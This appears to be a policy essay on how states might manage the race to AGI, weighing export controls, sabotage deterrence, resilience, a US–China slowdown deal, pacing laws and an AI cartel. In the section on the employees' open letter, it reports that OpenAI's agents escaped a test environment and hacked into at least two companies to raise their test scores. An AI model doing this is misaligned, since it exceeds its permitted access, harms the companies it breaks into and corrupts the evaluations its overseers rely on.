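In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay that made a cautious case for racing. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he thought world-transforming AI could be two years away. He wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, and favoured controls on chip exports to China. These controls seem to allow both speed and care, because American companies could spend longer on safety if China were further behind.

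The United States already restricts chip exports, so it would mainly need to enforce its rules better. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank IAPS, lists ways to check where chips are and who uses them that a government could set up in about a year. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay in TIME, recommends treating chips more like uranium, with close records of where they go and built-in limits on what the best ones can do.

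Even strict controls may not buy much time. If two countries have equally good algorithms and put the same share of their chips into their largest projects, then

lead in years = log(leader's compute / follower's compute) / log(yearly growth in effective compute).

The United States has about 5.4 times as much AI computing power as China. With effective compute growing elevenfold a year, this gives it a lead of about eight months. Halving China's computing power would extend that lead by only three and a half months.

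Those extra months could be very valuable if AGI is two years away and the first state to get it can stop the others from catching up. They would hardly matter if AGI is twenty years away, because China would have time to improve its own chip industry.

Companies can also get around the controls by using chips in other countries instead of smuggling them home. Kreps and colleagues cite a June 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese AI companies were flying suitcases of hard drives abroad to avoid the controls.

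Washington has also tried restricting the models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). Because the order covers citizens of allied countries, it gives them a reason to look for another supplier.

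The race could also lead the state that is losing to try to wreck the leader's project, if it expects to lose everything by coming second.

### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using that fear. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is the executive who told America in a newspaper advertisement to win "the AI war".

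Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a hurried bid for superintelligence threatens every other state. If the state making the bid loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it could threaten its rivals' survival. The rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling a training run or damaging a data centre. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the world is already approaching it. In the worked game, a credible threat of sabotage would reduce the payoff from racing alone.

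To keep the stand-off between rival states stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that they tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside. It still encourages states to compete by adopting AI-enabled weapons and making more chips at home. It also recommends keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists.

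The threat works only if a state can see a rival's bid coming. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* concludes that China would probably have time to notice and respond if the final advance took months or years. A big algorithmic breakthrough could catch China off guard, though IAPS thinks this would be surprising because progress has been fairly steady.

The events of 2026 are less reassuring, because outsiders had little good evidence of Anthropic's speed-up until the company let METR investigate. A foreign intelligence service would have to spy to discover such a speed-up.

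A state might also mistake an AI project for a bid for dominance. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 large AI projects, 50 are real bids. If spies recognise 90 percent of the real bids and wrongly suspect 10 percent of the other projects, they will raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

An attack could then start the war it was meant to prevent. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. If Fearon and IAPS are right that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, a nuclear-armed state also has less reason to risk attacking. MAIM therefore seems more useful as a warning about how rivals may react to a race than as a plan for managing one.

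### Why a leader might attack, and how to dissuade one

Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues examines how a government might come to attack a rival's AGI programme. Its leaders would first need a motive, such as a belief that the rival was about to monopolise AGI and that their own country's survival was at stake. A state that already had AGI might also attack to protect its lead. In either case, the leaders would then have to decide that attacking was better than living with the situation, as Japan's government did in 1941.

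Rival states could attack chip factories, power stations or the models, and they could threaten or kill researchers. But Mueller warns against assuming that China would want to do any of this. It might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, steal what it could and put the results to better use. It might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

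Mueller groups the ways to dissuade an attacker into three approaches, which he calls protect and preempt, threaten and respond, and reassure and reward.

A state can protect its AI facilities by hiding them, hardening them, or spreading them out. If it runs all its AI at one site and an attacker has a 30 percent chance of knocking that site out, the state has a 30 percent chance of losing everything. If it spreads the same capacity evenly over four such sites, its average loss is still 30 percent, but its chance of losing everything falls below 1 percent. The attacker can then no longer count on a decisive success, unless all four sites share a flaw. Most of these defences cost money up front, and an attacker will look for whatever the state left unprotected. A state could also strike its rival's weapons first, at the risk of starting a major war.

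Threats of retaliation can be cheaper, particularly for states that already have powerful armed forces. They should work well against large attacks, since nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously. But few people would believe a threat of nuclear war over a corrupted training run, and a state that expects to stay hidden has little to fear. Retaliating only against the attacker's AI may also fail to deter a state that is losing the race, which Mueller compares to a chess player who is happy to give up a rook for the opponent's queen.

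The remaining approach is to make peace more attractive. The leading state could share technology, be open about its plans, or even leave its own data centres vulnerable so that its rival could punish it for breaking a promise. Rewards work best if they continue only while the rival behaves well. Mueller also advises a leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military power to a nervous rival, though companies seeking investment have good reason to exaggerate it.

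A government can only partly combine these approaches, because MAIM requires that rivals be able to disable its data centres, and protection requires preventing that. Some measures, such as getting better at identifying who carried out a secret attack, are compatible with all of the approaches.

### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry resilient and find ways to counter any military capabilities its rivals gain from AI, rather than try to win the AGI race or slow it. The aim is for the United States to avoid disaster whoever gets AGI first.

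Some strategies for rival states draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry became more stable. Submarines that could survive a surprise attack, for example, gave each side less reason to fear such an attack and less reason to fire first. A country that could survive coming second in AI would likewise have less reason to race recklessly or attack the leader.

Resilience could also help a country compete. Jackson argues in his RAND paper on the "AI pentathlon" that if damaging AI incidents become common, the firms and states that handle them best could gain an advantage. A bank that can restore its systems in an hour can risk using AI in more of its work than one that needs a month.

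The strategy doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, and a government can begin at once. It would finish some of the work much sooner than the rest. If AGI arrived in two years, the country would have backup communications and better-protected computers but few new defences against AI-enabled forces.

Companies may resist paying for spare capacity they hope never to use, and the American government has limited influence over them. Rideout also does not slow other states down, and a country that can survive a rival's attack may still be helpless against a superintelligence that nobody controls. The strategy therefore appeals more to people who mainly fear other states than to those who mainly fear AI itself.

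### Plan A

The AI Futures Project mainly fears AI itself. It followed *AI 2027* with a scenario in which governments slow development down, which it published in July 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the United States and China make a deal, which the group calls Plan A. The group describes the deal as a recommendation and not a prediction. It would work roughly like this:

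1. In 2029 the two countries agree to avoid a reckless race. They take joint control of where factories send new AI chips, and trace the existing ones.
2. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can monitor what the other is doing.
3. Companies publish how they train their AI. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should be open about "everything but the model weights" (Axios' *First look*, 2026).
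4. Both countries raise a shared limit on AI's abilities at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts.
5. Companies keep these AIs in secure data centres and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

This would be slow only by the standards of the scenario, in which the American economy grows by about 85 percent in a year in the early 2030s and only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, according to an interview with Kokotajlo published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

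The two countries don't have to trust each other, because most AI chips are in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records show where many of the others went. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a co-writer of *AI 2027*, reports the group's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Getting the monitoring technology ready would take one to two years. Kokotajlo estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

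Other researchers also think verification is possible, though perhaps not so quickly. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately if governments let them in.

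Under Plan A, a country that hid 1.5 percent of its chips could run a secret project, but the AI Futures Project calculates that it would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Better algorithms would help the secret project too, and Plan A would make them public. If algorithms kept improving 2.8-fold a year, then after about four years the hidden chips could do as much as all of the country's chips can do today. The ten-year estimate is therefore plausible only if the deal also slows research on algorithms, or if an intelligence explosion needs far more computing power than the country now has.

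The deal might also collapse, as many arms-control agreements have. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years. Kokotajlo expects a new race would be much faster than the one the deal stopped, because countries would have built many more chips by then. He wants both sides to be able to destroy the data centres built since the deal, an arrangement the group calls "mutually assured compute destruction". This would be a form of MAIM that both countries had agreed to in advance. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, questions whether a faster race would necessarily be more dangerous, since people might have learned how to make AI safer in the meantime.

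Kokotajlo's group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. By these estimates, there is at most about a one-in-six chance that countries adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe.

Many critics reject the premise that superintelligence is coming soon. One of them is the journalist Timothy B. Lee, whose reaction Mowshowitz records in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Lee finds the scenario so implausible that he struggles to know where to start, and he doesn't accept that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. If the critics are right, Plan A would impose heavy burdens to prevent something that wasn't about to happen.

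*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter deal, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research until AI development could proceed safely. People could keep using today's safe applications. The halt might have to last for decades, during which better chips and algorithms would make it easier to train dangerous AI in secret.

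### Smaller steps towards a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked for something more modest in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Amodei signed it, and by the next day it had more than 1,200 signatories (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

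The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. Mowshowitz emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. But if governments later chose a deal like Plan A, they would already have the monitoring equipment.

The letter came out a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies to improve their test scores. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

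*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law that would require leading laboratories to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work on their premises. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

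The wait would slow AI research more as AI sped that research up. If a company produces a much stronger model every six months, adding two to three months to each cycle slows it by 25 to 33 percent. If AI has cut the cycle to two months, the same wait slows it by 50 to 60 percent. These are upper limits, because staff could keep working with the older model while they waited.

An American law wouldn't bind China. If the American lead is about eight months, three or four such waits could use it up. Kokotajlo thinks this is a smaller problem than it sounds, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. He now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules.

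David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's proposal as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). A company as large as Anthropic can afford testing that a small rival can't, and it might welcome a rule that made it harder to overtake. But the wait would also hold back Anthropic and give its competitors time to catch up. Congress could reduce the danger of capture by applying the law only to the most capable models and leaving the testing to people the companies don't pay.

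### A cartel to keep military AI recognisable

In the last chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that states can control AI the way they control nuclear weapons. They think AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian forms look almost the same and both are deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces.

An inspector who studied an AI model closely enough to spot a military use might also learn how the company trained it and where the country's armed forces were weak, whereas an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's weapons. A state would refuse to allow such inspections of its AI models, but without them its rivals couldn't tell whether it was cheating on an agreement.

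This objection is stronger against limits on how states use AI than against limits on how much AI they train, because an inspector can count the chips in a data centre without knowing what the finished model is for. Plan A goes further and asks companies to publish the kind of research that Vaynman and Volpe expect them and their governments to protect.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make military AI easy to recognise, for example by giving it digital watermarks, running it on special chips or keeping it on separate networks. This would not limit AI itself, but rivals could see more of each other's military build-up and might later agree to limit the most dangerous parts. The cartel would supply military AI only to countries that followed its rules.

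Political choices have made weapons easier to recognise in the past. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed space rockets and long-range nuclear missiles in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into underground silos to protect them, while the space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could tell the two apart.

Companies might join because governments are big customers or because they fear being excluded. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year in lost business.

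Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel can work only if nobody can keep a secret lead for long, such a lead would bring only a limited advantage, and the rules don't expose companies' secrets. They assume AGI will arrive in the early to mid-2030s, with the United States and China roughly level. If the first state to get AGI could use a few months' lead to eliminate its rivals, no member could safely trust the others.

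Armed forces are also moving in the opposite direction. The Pentagon now gives its staff civilian chatbots, and under the proposal it would have to separate systems it has only just combined. A watermark identifies only the states that use it, so the cartel would need audits to find unmarked military AI. Those audits would bring back some of the secrecy problems the proposal is meant to avoid.

### The Paris Call and the UN request

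Governments have so far agreed on much less than any of these plans would require. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

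The signatories set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the phrase "where appropriate" leaves them a lot of freedom. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. A warning system that includes OpenAI and Anthropic could still be useful, but neither a slowdown nor a cartel can work without the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power.

Two weeks later, on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked all countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His request has no signatories, and he can't make governments act on it. If they met his deadline, they would have a framework in late 2027 but would still need to set up whatever inspections it required.

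### Which strategies are still feasible

The table measures time from the end of 2026. A strategy is feasible if states could get it working before AGI arrives, even if they seem unlikely to choose it. Nobody has published a reliable set-up time for deterrence by sabotage or for the cartel, so the estimates for these two strategies are the least certain.

| Strategy | Time to set up | AGI in two years | AGI in seven years | AGI in twenty years |
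|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, with export controls | About a year for better enforcement | Feasible, but the lead may be only months | Feasible, but weaker as China improves its own chips | Controls unlikely to preserve a lead |
| Deter by threatening sabotage | Immediate for threats, probably years for reliable detection and agreed limits | Feasible, with a high risk of false alarms | Feasible if rivals can see each other's largest projects | Doubtful if small, hidden sites can train dangerous AI |
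| Ride out the transition | Months for basic measures, over ten years for new weapons | Partly feasible | Mostly feasible | Feasible |
| Slow down by agreement | One to several years for verification, plus negotiations | Short waits and basic inspections only, unless talks succeed almost at once | Feasible | Feasible if talks begin later, but hard to sustain for the whole period |
| Form an AI cartel | Probably several years | First standards only | Feasible if no state expects a decisive lead | Feasible if states act before military and civilian AI merge |
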